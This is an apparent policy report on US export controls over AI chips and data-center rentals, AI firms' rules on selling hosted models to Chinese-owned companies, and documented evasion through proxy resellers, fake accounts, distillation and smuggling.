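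*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) calls the threshold low and correctly says it covers almost any AI data center. A Chinese developer can still train a decent model, or run one for paying customers, at a site below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its main model of late 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. The same job would take about five months on 757 H800s. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled its weights, would take more than ten years on those chips at typical efficiency. The limit therefore rules out training a frontier model at one unlicensed site.

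BIS adds up the computing power within a single data center or across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one. Suppose an operator has four sites and rents a Chinese firm 400 H100s at each. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the four are linked, the total is 25.3 million and the operator's supplier needs a license.

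The same firm might instead rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, for 3,500 in all. None of the data centers would exceed the threshold, which applies to what each data center provides, not to a customer's total. The five clusters would be a poor substitute for one large cluster in training, where chips have to exchange results constantly, but they would be nearly as good for answering users' questions, because each answer can come from a different site.

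It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A data center that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms exceeds the limit only if the two are added together. An operator that wants to keep getting chips would be wise to assume they are. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way customers are added together to be key subjects in the public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

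### Which customers count as Chinese?

BIS kept the headquarters test it already used for chip sales, so the new control has the same gaps. For example, it may not cover a company that a Chinese citizen owns personally, or a Chinese start-up that has actually moved its head office to Singapore.

BIS requires data centers and exporters to conduct due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, including minority stakes that would not make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese. A 20 percent Chinese shareholder does not by itself trigger the license requirement, but a data center that never asked about the customer's shareholders would have a weak defense if the customer turned out to be a front.

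BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the largest recommender systems in the world and also develop leading AI models. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and a data center operator usually cannot see which of these a customer is doing. The operator can read what the customer promised in the contract, and BIS presumably expects it to act on warning signs.

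### Rentals that began before the rule

Many Chinese firms were already renting more than 12 million TPP when BIS published the rule. The data centers they rent from have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19, 2026), to obtain a license if they want to keep serving these firms. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

BIS's wording is unusual, since it normally threatens fines. It probably didn't here because a data center that keeps renting the same chips to the same customer has not exported anything or changed the chips' use, so it may not have done anything that requires a license under the EAR. BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand or replace its servers every few years, but less so to one that has all the chips it needs and is willing to run them until they wear out.

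### Five countries and an American exception

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS says the risk of diversion in these countries is higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS separately provides a 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way.

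This requirement does not apply if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter meets the reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

Suppose Microsoft and a Singaporean company each build a data center in Johor and order 5,000 Nvidia chips. The supplier can ship to Microsoft without a license if it files reports, but it needs a license to ship to the Singaporean company, even if that company's only customers are Malaysian hospitals. Whatever its merits for security, the rule gives American cloud companies a large advantage over local ones.

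Even with the exception, Microsoft faces limits on who can rent the chips. If it provided 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer in Johor, the data center rule would apply, because that rule covers data centers in every foreign country, whoever owns them. An operator's ownership therefore determines whether it needs permission to get chips, but whether a customer can rent a large number of them depends on who owns the customer.

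The November rule also covers chip production. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had set up a presumption that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers. Factories and packaging companies must overcome that presumption before they can ship the chips freely. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have had a factory in Taiwan make chips it had designed itself.

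BIS has also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could restrict their exports to the United States, require licenses for chips sent there, lower their status under the EAR, or put companies on the Entity List.

### Were the old rentals legal?

BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to users in countries where exporting the chips required a license. It bases this on BIS's own advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014.

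BIS's best argument is probably that some of these deals were effectively sales to Chinese companies. The May 2026 guidance describes the older control as covering exports "to" entities with Chinese headquarters, while the November rule describes it as covering exports "for" them. The difference matters in a case like Jakarta, where Indosat reportedly had its Chinese customer, INF Tech, before it had the chips. BIS could argue the chips were for INF Tech and Indosat was just holding them.

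Data center operators can reasonably reply that Indosat owned the machines, could rent them to someone else later, and was providing a service that BIS had told the industry was outside the EAR. In May 2025, BIS warned that exporters might need a license to supply a foreign cloud company that would train AI models for Chinese customers, but it limited the warning to models that would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters could reasonably have inferred that ordinary commercial training was allowed.

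If BIS's reading is right, the maximum civil penalty on a $100 million sale of servers would be $200 million. The penalties against Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch all concerned goods, software or technology that a restricted customer received, so they do not help settle whether renting is different. The advisory opinions would at least give a company a strong case for leniency.

### Who wrote it, and other objections

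BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS did not say why it included this in the announcement. But Treasury Secretary Bessent was publicly blaming Commerce that month for delay in listing Megaspeed, so the departments were at odds over chip controls.

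BIS's staff have to answer exporters' questions, decide on license applications and bring enforcement cases under a rule that other agencies drafted. Exporters could not point out ambiguities beforehand, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on ECRA for its authority to issue the rule this way. The argument for speed is fair, since a long comment period would have given Chinese firms time to sign leases and suppliers time to ship. But much of the rule depends on details that operators understand better than officials do, such as what makes two data centers "linked".

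China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The new rule also fits poorly with US policy on selling chips directly to China. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licenses to sell China chips about as powerful as the H200, subject to conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). For example, a testing laboratory must check each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H200s may therefore depend on a case-by-case license whether it buys them for Shanghai or rents them in Johor. In both cases the government at least has some say over who gets the chips, which it lacked for rentals before November.

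### The first weeks

Within days, banks had slowed or paused financing for Asian data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a November 25 Bloomberg report cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, and banks were asking for export-control clauses in the contracts. No borrower was reported to have lost a deal altogether. Lenders have reason to be careful, because a data center that cannot get a license may lose the tenant whose rent would repay the loan.

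AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on four unnamed people, reports that the three companies plan to spend some of the money they had set aside for Nvidia chips and rented computing in 2027 on Chinese products instead. This supports the view that the rule is making offshore computing harder to get, or at least riskier to rely on, but the story does not show how much computing the companies will lose. The rule will slow the companies down if Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips to replace what they had planned to rent. Otherwise, its main effect may be to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers.

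The announcements also came before the February deadline. Companies may be delaying purchases until they know whether BIS will grant licenses, and a few early approvals could bring some of the money back.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote access roughly means a foreign person using a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service from a different location than the item. The bill would not itself prohibit any rental, since Commerce would still have to write rules. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

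The November rule already does much of what the bill's supporters wanted, but it has one large gap. Shipping a chip from California to a data center in Virginia is not an export, and "in-country transfer" refers only to transfers within a foreign country. The rule therefore appears not to stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 chips in Virginia, although it would require someone to get a license for 758 H100s in Johor. American cloud companies may refuse such customers anyway, and they know that officials are watching. But the rule, which is meant to keep advanced computing from Chinese developers, arguably leaves them free to use the data centers that Washington can inspect most easily.

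With power over remote access, BIS could close that gap by regulating the rental itself. It could also deal directly with chips already abroad before November, instead of relying on threats about future supply. And it could cap each customer's total rentals, which would stop a company from spreading its work over five unrelated data centers. To enforce the cap, though, someone would have to collect rental records from competing companies in several countries, and the bill would not make those companies more willing to share them.

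The main weakness in the government's June order against Anthropic was that using a hosted model may not be an export. The bill could help with that, but Commerce would still have to specify which models it was controlling.

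## Who can buy US model access through a foreign subsidiary?

As of early December 2026, US law generally lets an American AI company sell hosted access to its models to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The main exceptions are customers under sanctions and customers doing weapons or military-intelligence work. AI companies therefore mostly decide for themselves whom to serve. Anthropic refuses majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. OpenAI and Google serve some of them outside mainland China, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to companies in China.

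### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already barred people from using its models in China and other places it does not support, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025) extended the ban to organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported place, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such places. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

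Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad cannot easily resist. It also feared distillation of its models and competition with American companies. The rule cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

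Anthropic's ownership threshold looks like OFAC's, but its rule covers far more companies. OFAC counts only stakes held by parties it has blocked, while Anthropic counts stakes held by any company headquartered in an unsupported place, even one accused of no wrongdoing. On its face, the rule bars Geely-owned Volvo Cars. It would presumably also bar a Singapore start-up in which two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 percent.

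Anthropic's percentage test would not bar an evenly split joint venture between a Chinese and a Singaporean company, because it applies only when the Chinese stake is more than half. OFAC would block the same venture if the Chinese partner were on its list. Anthropic could still refuse the venture under the broader wording about control, but the announcement does not explain how to judge control or how to count a stake held through a holding company.

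Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its regional policy part of every business customer's contract. Customers must help Anthropic verify their identity when it reasonably asks, and may not resell access without its approval. The policy also binds the customer's users, so a Singapore software firm with no Chinese owners could breach its contract by offering a Claude-based product to a Chinese-owned client. Anthropic can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes that a customer or user is breaking the policy.

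### The Singapore sales

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had been supplying AI models and services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI and Google both confirmed it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. All three Chinese groups develop their own AI models and were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. They bought access over the internet, not copies of the models. Press accounts give no figure for how much they bought.

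OpenAI responded that it blocks direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies buy access in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation. It added that a company's origin is not the only factor in its decisions, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). It also disclosed that in June it had suspended users affiliated with Alibaba from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, because it suspected distillation. It had reported the matter to the US government but told the newspaper only after being asked about its sales, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

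Google responded that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It conceded that geographical restrictions alone do not stop sophisticated users, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) also reports.

OpenAI's approach has some merit because a seller can monitor a large customer that buys under its own name, while a banned customer may return under someone else's. The Alibaba suspension is some evidence that the monitoring works. But the company has not said how many answers those users collected before OpenAI noticed, and a customer that has already trained a model on the answers loses little when its account is closed.

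The sales were legal because none of the US restrictions fitted them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, explains that US controls rest on named companies and named places, and the Singapore units were neither. More precisely:

- BIS's headquarters test would have caught all three subsidiaries, but it applies to advanced chips.
- The Entity List restricts items subject to the EAR, which hosted access probably is not. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, listing a parent would not have covered its subsidiaries anyway.
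- OFAC's sanctions do cover services, but OFAC had not blocked the parents.

The Singapore subsidiaries mostly got around the sellers' own rule against serving customers in China, and did so with the sellers' consent. Many reports presented the subsidiaries as a way around American law, but the gaps in that law that allowed these sales would apparently also have let OpenAI sell to Alibaba's head office in Hangzhou.

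### What the Pentagon's list forbids

Section 1260H of a defense law enacted in January 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The list mainly limits the Pentagon's own purchases, and listing a company restricts the department's ability to contract with it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Under a later law, a ban on contracting directly with listed companies took effect on June 30, 2026, and a ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect a year later.

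The list restricts what the Pentagon buys from Alibaba, whereas the Singapore sales were to Alibaba. It does not freeze a company's property, require anyone to get an export license, or forbid private American companies to sell to it. Google can sell AI services to both the Pentagon and Alibaba without breaching the contracting ban, provided that it does not supply the Pentagon with Alibaba's products.

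A listing can still hurt a company, because banks, investors and customers may treat it as a warning. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious". The two committee chairs and other Republicans in Congress have urged the Pentagon to add DeepSeek and 16 more companies. Being listed would not stop DeepSeek from buying access to an American model.

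Chris McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations expert and former Biden administration official quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, argues that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, whichever country they connect from. That would require a new rule. The Pentagon's list would be a poor basis for it, because the list names companies for their military ties and would miss a young AI company not known to have any.

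### Microsoft and the other clouds

Many businesses buy access to AI models from a cloud company that also sells them storage and computing. If the model's developer and the cloud company have different policies on China, the contract between those two companies determines whose policy applies.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI lets it set its own policy for selling OpenAI's models in China. According to unnamed sources in Ford and Hawkins, *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Bloomberg, June 2026), ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on its AI and cloud services. Other large customers include Tencent, the payments company Ant Group and the delivery company Meituan. Much of their spending supports business outside China. The Azure cloud division's AI revenue in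 China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, although China provided only about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's total revenue in 2024.

Microsoft's customers in China do not need a foreign subsidiary to buy access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI keep the models out of data centers in China for fear of theft, so a customer in Beijing connects to machines in Singapore or another country. Microsoft sells only to established companies in China, and it uses automated monitoring to help prevent customers from building competing products. But Ford and Hawkins report that it does not monitor Chinese customers more closely than others, and OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to prevent distillation.

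Anthropic kept more control over its cloud sales. Under its terms (Anthropic, 2024), a customer who bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service also became Anthropic's customer. On Google's cloud, Anthropic allowed use only in the countries it supported. The 2025 ownership rule also covers cloud customers, The Decoder reports, and Microsoft does not sell Anthropic's models in China.

Chinese companies still got access to Claude. Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, accessed through a company intranet connected to its Singapore entity, according to people quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* reports that other companies used cloud providers. Anthropic announced new measures in early July to close some of these routes,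 and admitted that the ban is difficult to enforce.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic began requiring some customers to submit a government photo ID and a live picture of themselves. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's coding tool the same week, though he did not know whether the new policy was the reason, according to Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. An ID check can show who a person is but not who owns their employer, so a Singaporean engineer at Ant's Singapore office would pass it.

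### The Singapore customer under each company's terms

In the earlier example, the Chinese company A owns 30 percent of a Singapore customer and 60 percent of a holding company that owns another 25 percent of the customer. Under Anthropic's percentage test, A's total would be 55 percent if the holding company's stake counts in full, as OFAC would count it, but 45 percent if it counts in proportion to A's share of the holding company. Either way, A would direct most of the votes, so the customer would probably fail the control test.

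If A owned only 40 percent of the holding company, the holding company's headquarters would matter, unlike under OFAC's rule. A holding company based in Shanghai is a company from an unsupported region, so its 25 percent would count regardless of who owned it, and the total would again be 55 percent. If it were based in Singapore, the total would be 30 or 40 percent, depending on how Anthropic counts. Anthropic would then have to look at who runs the customer and whether any of the remaining investors are Chinese companies.

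The other sellers would not need this arithmetic, judging by what is known of their policies:

| Seller | What it considers | Could the Singapore customer buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Location, ownership and control | No, if A controls it or Chinese companies own more than half |
| OpenAI | Location, whether it can monitor the customer, and conduct | Probably, unless OpenAI suspects distillation |
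| Google | Location and conduct | Yes |
| Microsoft, selling OpenAI's models | Its own policy, which favors established companies | Probably, and A itself might be able to buy from China |

OpenAI still restricts access by location. If the customer's programmers worked from Shanghai, OpenAI would treat their connections as coming from an unsupported place. In 2024 it announced that it would tighten its blocking of such traffic, including from Hong Kong, according to Chen's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Google sells in Hong Kong, so the two companies that accept Chinese-owned customers differ on which locations they support.

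In the example, the customer buys from a reseller that the developer's Irish subsidiary supplies. That reseller would need Anthropic's express approval if the developer were Anthropic. A Singapore buyer's contract would be with the American parent, because Anthropic's Irish company signs only with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The same regional policy applies under both contracts, so buying from the Irish company gives a customer no advantage. Under most US sanctions programs, by contrast, it matters a great deal whether the seller is the American parent or its foreign subsidiary.

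### Since July

By early December, neither OpenAI nor Google was known to have adopted an ownership ban like Anthropic's, and Anthropic still listed its Supported Regions Policy among its legal documents. But the dispute over distillation had grown. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying its models on a wide scale. Sellers that trust their monitoring more than ownership tests have to explain such accusations, though Moonshot may not have bought access openly through a subsidiary.

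The US government's main actions were the November chip rule and the Entity List entry for Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Neither clearly restricts access to hosted models, so an AI company could probably still sell Apex an account, although a cautious one would refuse. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) reports that Singapore's government is trying to keep its access to advanced chips under the new rule.

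Chinese developers may feel the chip rule more. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months but expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more in the worst case, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Company rules against government rules

A company can set rules for its hosted models without deciding whether using them is an export. Anthropic needed only to change its terms to do this. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, had to rest on existing law, and critics could attack the provisions he cited.

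Anthropic adopted its majority-ownership test 25 days before BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. BIS soon suspended its rule in a trade deal with China, while Anthropic's remained in force. China had nothing to offer Anthropic in a similar deal, since the company does not sell there. However, Anthropic could drop its rule with 30 days' notice, without approval from a legislature or court.

Company rules are much less consistent. ByteDance's Beijing office cannot buy a GPT model from OpenAI but can buy one from Microsoft, while Anthropic won't sell to ByteDance anywhere. A government rule could hold every seller to the same standard, but that standard might still be unclear, as the doubts about BIS's headquarters test showed.

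Inconsistency also weakens the strictest company's rule. If Anthropic turns away a Singapore subsidiary, the subsidiary can buy a capable American model from a rival. Anthropic loses the sale, and the security benefit is small unless its models are well ahead of its rivals'. This is a good argument for a public rule if the aim is to keep such models from Chinese companies. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which lobbies for strong export controls, because a public rule would put its rivals under the same restriction.

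Competition can also give companies a reason not to sell. A developer may lose more when customers copy its model than it earned from them, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to cut off Alibaba. Microsoft has less reason to be strict about GPT models, because it collects the revenue while OpenAI bears much of the damage from copying.

A customer refused by mistake has little recourse. Suppose a Chinese investor sold its majority stake in a Singapore start-up last year, but Anthropic relies on an old ownership database and suspends the account. Anthropic's terms require it to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. If the two sides still disagree, they must try to settle informally for 45 days before the start-up can take the case to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. Even if the start-up wins, it can't expect much compensation, because the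 terms exclude lost profits and any liability for a suspension. Anthropic could also end the contract with 30 days' notice.

Suing the government, particularly Commerce, is not easy either, but it sometimes works. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won a court order against its inclusion on an earlier version of the Pentagon's list, and the Pentagon then removed the company.

The two sets of rules differ most in their penalties. Breaking the EAR can bring large fines and, if willful, prison. A customer that breaks Anthropic's rules loses its account. Anthropic could also claim damages, but its terms limit most claims by either side to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $1 million on Claude in that period and trained a rival model on the answers might therefore owe at most $1 million, unless a court refused to apply the limit to deliberate fraud. An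 AI company that exempts a large customer from its own ownership rule faces no penalty, because it has broken no export control, and it has no duty to disclose the exemption.

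## What failures and evasion does the record predict for AI?

Anthropic's ownership rule works on customers who are honest about their owners. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary applies for an account under its own name, Anthropic can refuse it. Many of the customers in the sanctions cases instead bought through a new company, a firm in a third country or a reseller, or gave a false location. Some got help from a salesperson, or from a business that the seller had acquired but never brought under its checks.

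Customers shut out of American AI have already used most of these routes. There is good evidence that Chinese developers reach American models through resellers and accounts with false locations, and that AI chips reach China through Southeast Asia, though nobody knows how many. Evidence of help from insiders is scattered, and there is almost none about acquired businesses. Violations of those two kinds took years to surface at SAP and Cadence, so it is too early to conclude much from how little evidence there is.

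### What Anthropic found in its own records

Most of the public evidence about hosted models comes from Anthropic and concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for an office worker who uses Claude every day.

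The developers used proxy services, businesses that resell access to American models through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic looked for accounts that acted together, for example by sharing payment methods. It then used IP addresses and other technical data to identify who was behind them, and traced some to individual DeepSeek researchers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

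Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
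| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total. Part of the increase may come from better detection. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Either Alibaba's use then grew very quickly, or Anthropic later recognized more of the traffic as Alibaba's. If Anthropic missed traffic at first, all of these counts may be too low.

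These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls, which such findings help justify. But it named the companies, dates and amounts, and Ruberry reported that OpenAI has separately accused Moonshot of the same thing. The attribution is probably the weakest part, because Anthropic can see thousands of accounts acting together but has to infer who is using them. Some of the accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

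### New companies and new accounts

BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop purchases like those of Haucore, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Inspur. BIS listed Inspur in March 2023, but in the summer of 2024 Haucore was still receiving chipmaking equipment from firms in California, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to tender documents that Kharon reviewed. In 2021, Haucore had supplied a laser component to an institute in China's nuclear weapons complex. The equipment sales may well have been legal, because Inspur's listing did not cover its subsidiaries. US authorities have since designated Haucore too.

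The nearest case in AI is a proxy service that Anthropic says MiniMax set up through a shell company. The shell has no obvious connection to MiniMax and doesn't disclose one. It sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges for training. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a reseller might offer only American models because its customers cannot buy them directly. This is also a single case, and Anthropic has not named the shell.

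Evidence that banned users come back under new accounts is much stronger. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. New companies also replace those that BIS lists, but registering a company takes days and leaves a public record, while proxy services open accounts by the thousand. An agency could never keep up by publishing a new listing for each replacement account. Anthropic has therefore started to link suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so it can act against all of them together.

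### Trade through third countries

Economists have measured this kind of evasion most carefully for Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom banned many exports to Russia, but neighboring countries such as Kazakhstan could still buy the same goods and send them on.

In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) examined exports from the sanctioning countries to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, product by product. If the three countries were buying more of everything, exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods should have grown at similar rates. Exports of sanctioned goods grew faster, which suggests that some were being re-exported to Russia. But the extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia, and the method cannot show where any particular shipment ended up.

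*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), a study by Ukraine's KSE Institute, found much more evasion for goods that matter to Russia's military. Using Russian import records, it estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", such as the chips used in missiles and drones, in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions. The quantity may have fallen more, because the study measured value and middlemen charge more for sanctioned goods.

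The two results are compatible. Sanctions can cut total trade sharply while the goods a government wants most keep arriving, because it will pay whatever it costs to get them indirectly. Chinese AI developers want advanced chips badly enough to do the same. Middlemen already operate in Southeast Asia, though much of what they did was legal until November. Besides Megaspeed, they include Speedmatrix, which ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

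AI chips should be easier to control than most of what Russia buys. Thousands of distributors sell ordinary electronic components, which can cost a few dollars each and are so small that hundreds fit in a suitcase. By contrast, Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, a few manufacturers build them into servers, and each server costs as much as a house. A maker could ask customers where its servers are and refuse further sales to any who would not show them.

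### How many AI chips reach China illegally?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from public evidence such as press investigations, court cases and Chinese sellers' advertisements. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

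The range is wide enough to support opposite conclusions about whether the controls are working. But even the low end, 10,000 chips, is a useful number. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips, so the low end would fill almost five clusters of that size.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, after the United States tightened its rules that spring. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is about 40,000 chips, or 160,000 a year at the same rate. This is close to the median estimate for 2024 but only weakly supports it, because it covers a different year, the price is a guess, and both estimates depend on the part of the trade that journalists and researchers could see.

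The largest known criminal case suggests that the low end is too low, at least for 2025. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over a scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants gave false documents to Super Micro's compliance staff and set up dummy servers for inspectors. The charges are unproven. If they are true, an inspection that only counts machines can be fooled, which also makes Megaspeed's clean inspections in 2025 less reassuring.

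### Users whom the provider cannot see

SAP's cloud businesses sold to companies that passed access on to people in Iran. AI resellers have gone further, because some of their users do not know which company's model they are using.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be connected to the Chinese military, entered surveillance data about one person, thinking the model was Moonshot's Kimi. An IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defense ministry thought the model was DeepSeek.

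Neither user was evading anything. A provider could not have screened them by name or ownership, because it could see only the fake accounts that forwarded their requests. If the Russian operator was working for a party that OFAC had blocked, Anthropic may have broken American sanctions without knowing it. OFAC could then accuse DeepSeek of causing the violation, as it accused CSE TransTel. It would have little reason to penalize Anthropic, which was deceived and published the facts itself.

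Records of a legitimate customer's exchanges with a model can also be sold. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. The vendors got them from intermediaries, such as apps that pass their users' requests to several models and save the answers. A designer in Berlin who used such an app for an ordinary job could help to train a Chinese model, and SenseTime would not need an account to get the data.

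A contract that bans resale, as Anthropic's does, gives the provider grounds to close an intermediary's account but does not help it detect the resale. Microsoft could at least have demanded the names of its resellers' customers, but an AI provider would need to know what every app does with the text it receives, and copying text leaves no trace.

The evidence for hidden users is stronger than for most of the other patterns, because Anthropic described particular users and what they were doing. Collecting it also raises a privacy problem, since Anthropic examined strangers' conversations to get it. A provider that promised never to look at requests would find it much harder to catch resellers.

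### False locations

Binance's customers used VPNs to disguise their location. Moonshot forwarded its requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic sells openly. If Moonshot spread its 300,000 requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day over ten days. Neither the location nor the volume would have shown that an individual account was fraudulent.

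Anthropic can require users to prove their identity if their accounts show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This is a better test than an IP address, because a proxy service needs a real person with identity documents for each account. But services can pay people to lend their identities, much as Binance users in sanctioned countries kept trading with documents from elsewhere. The checks make each account more expensive, which most affects operators that need thousands of them.

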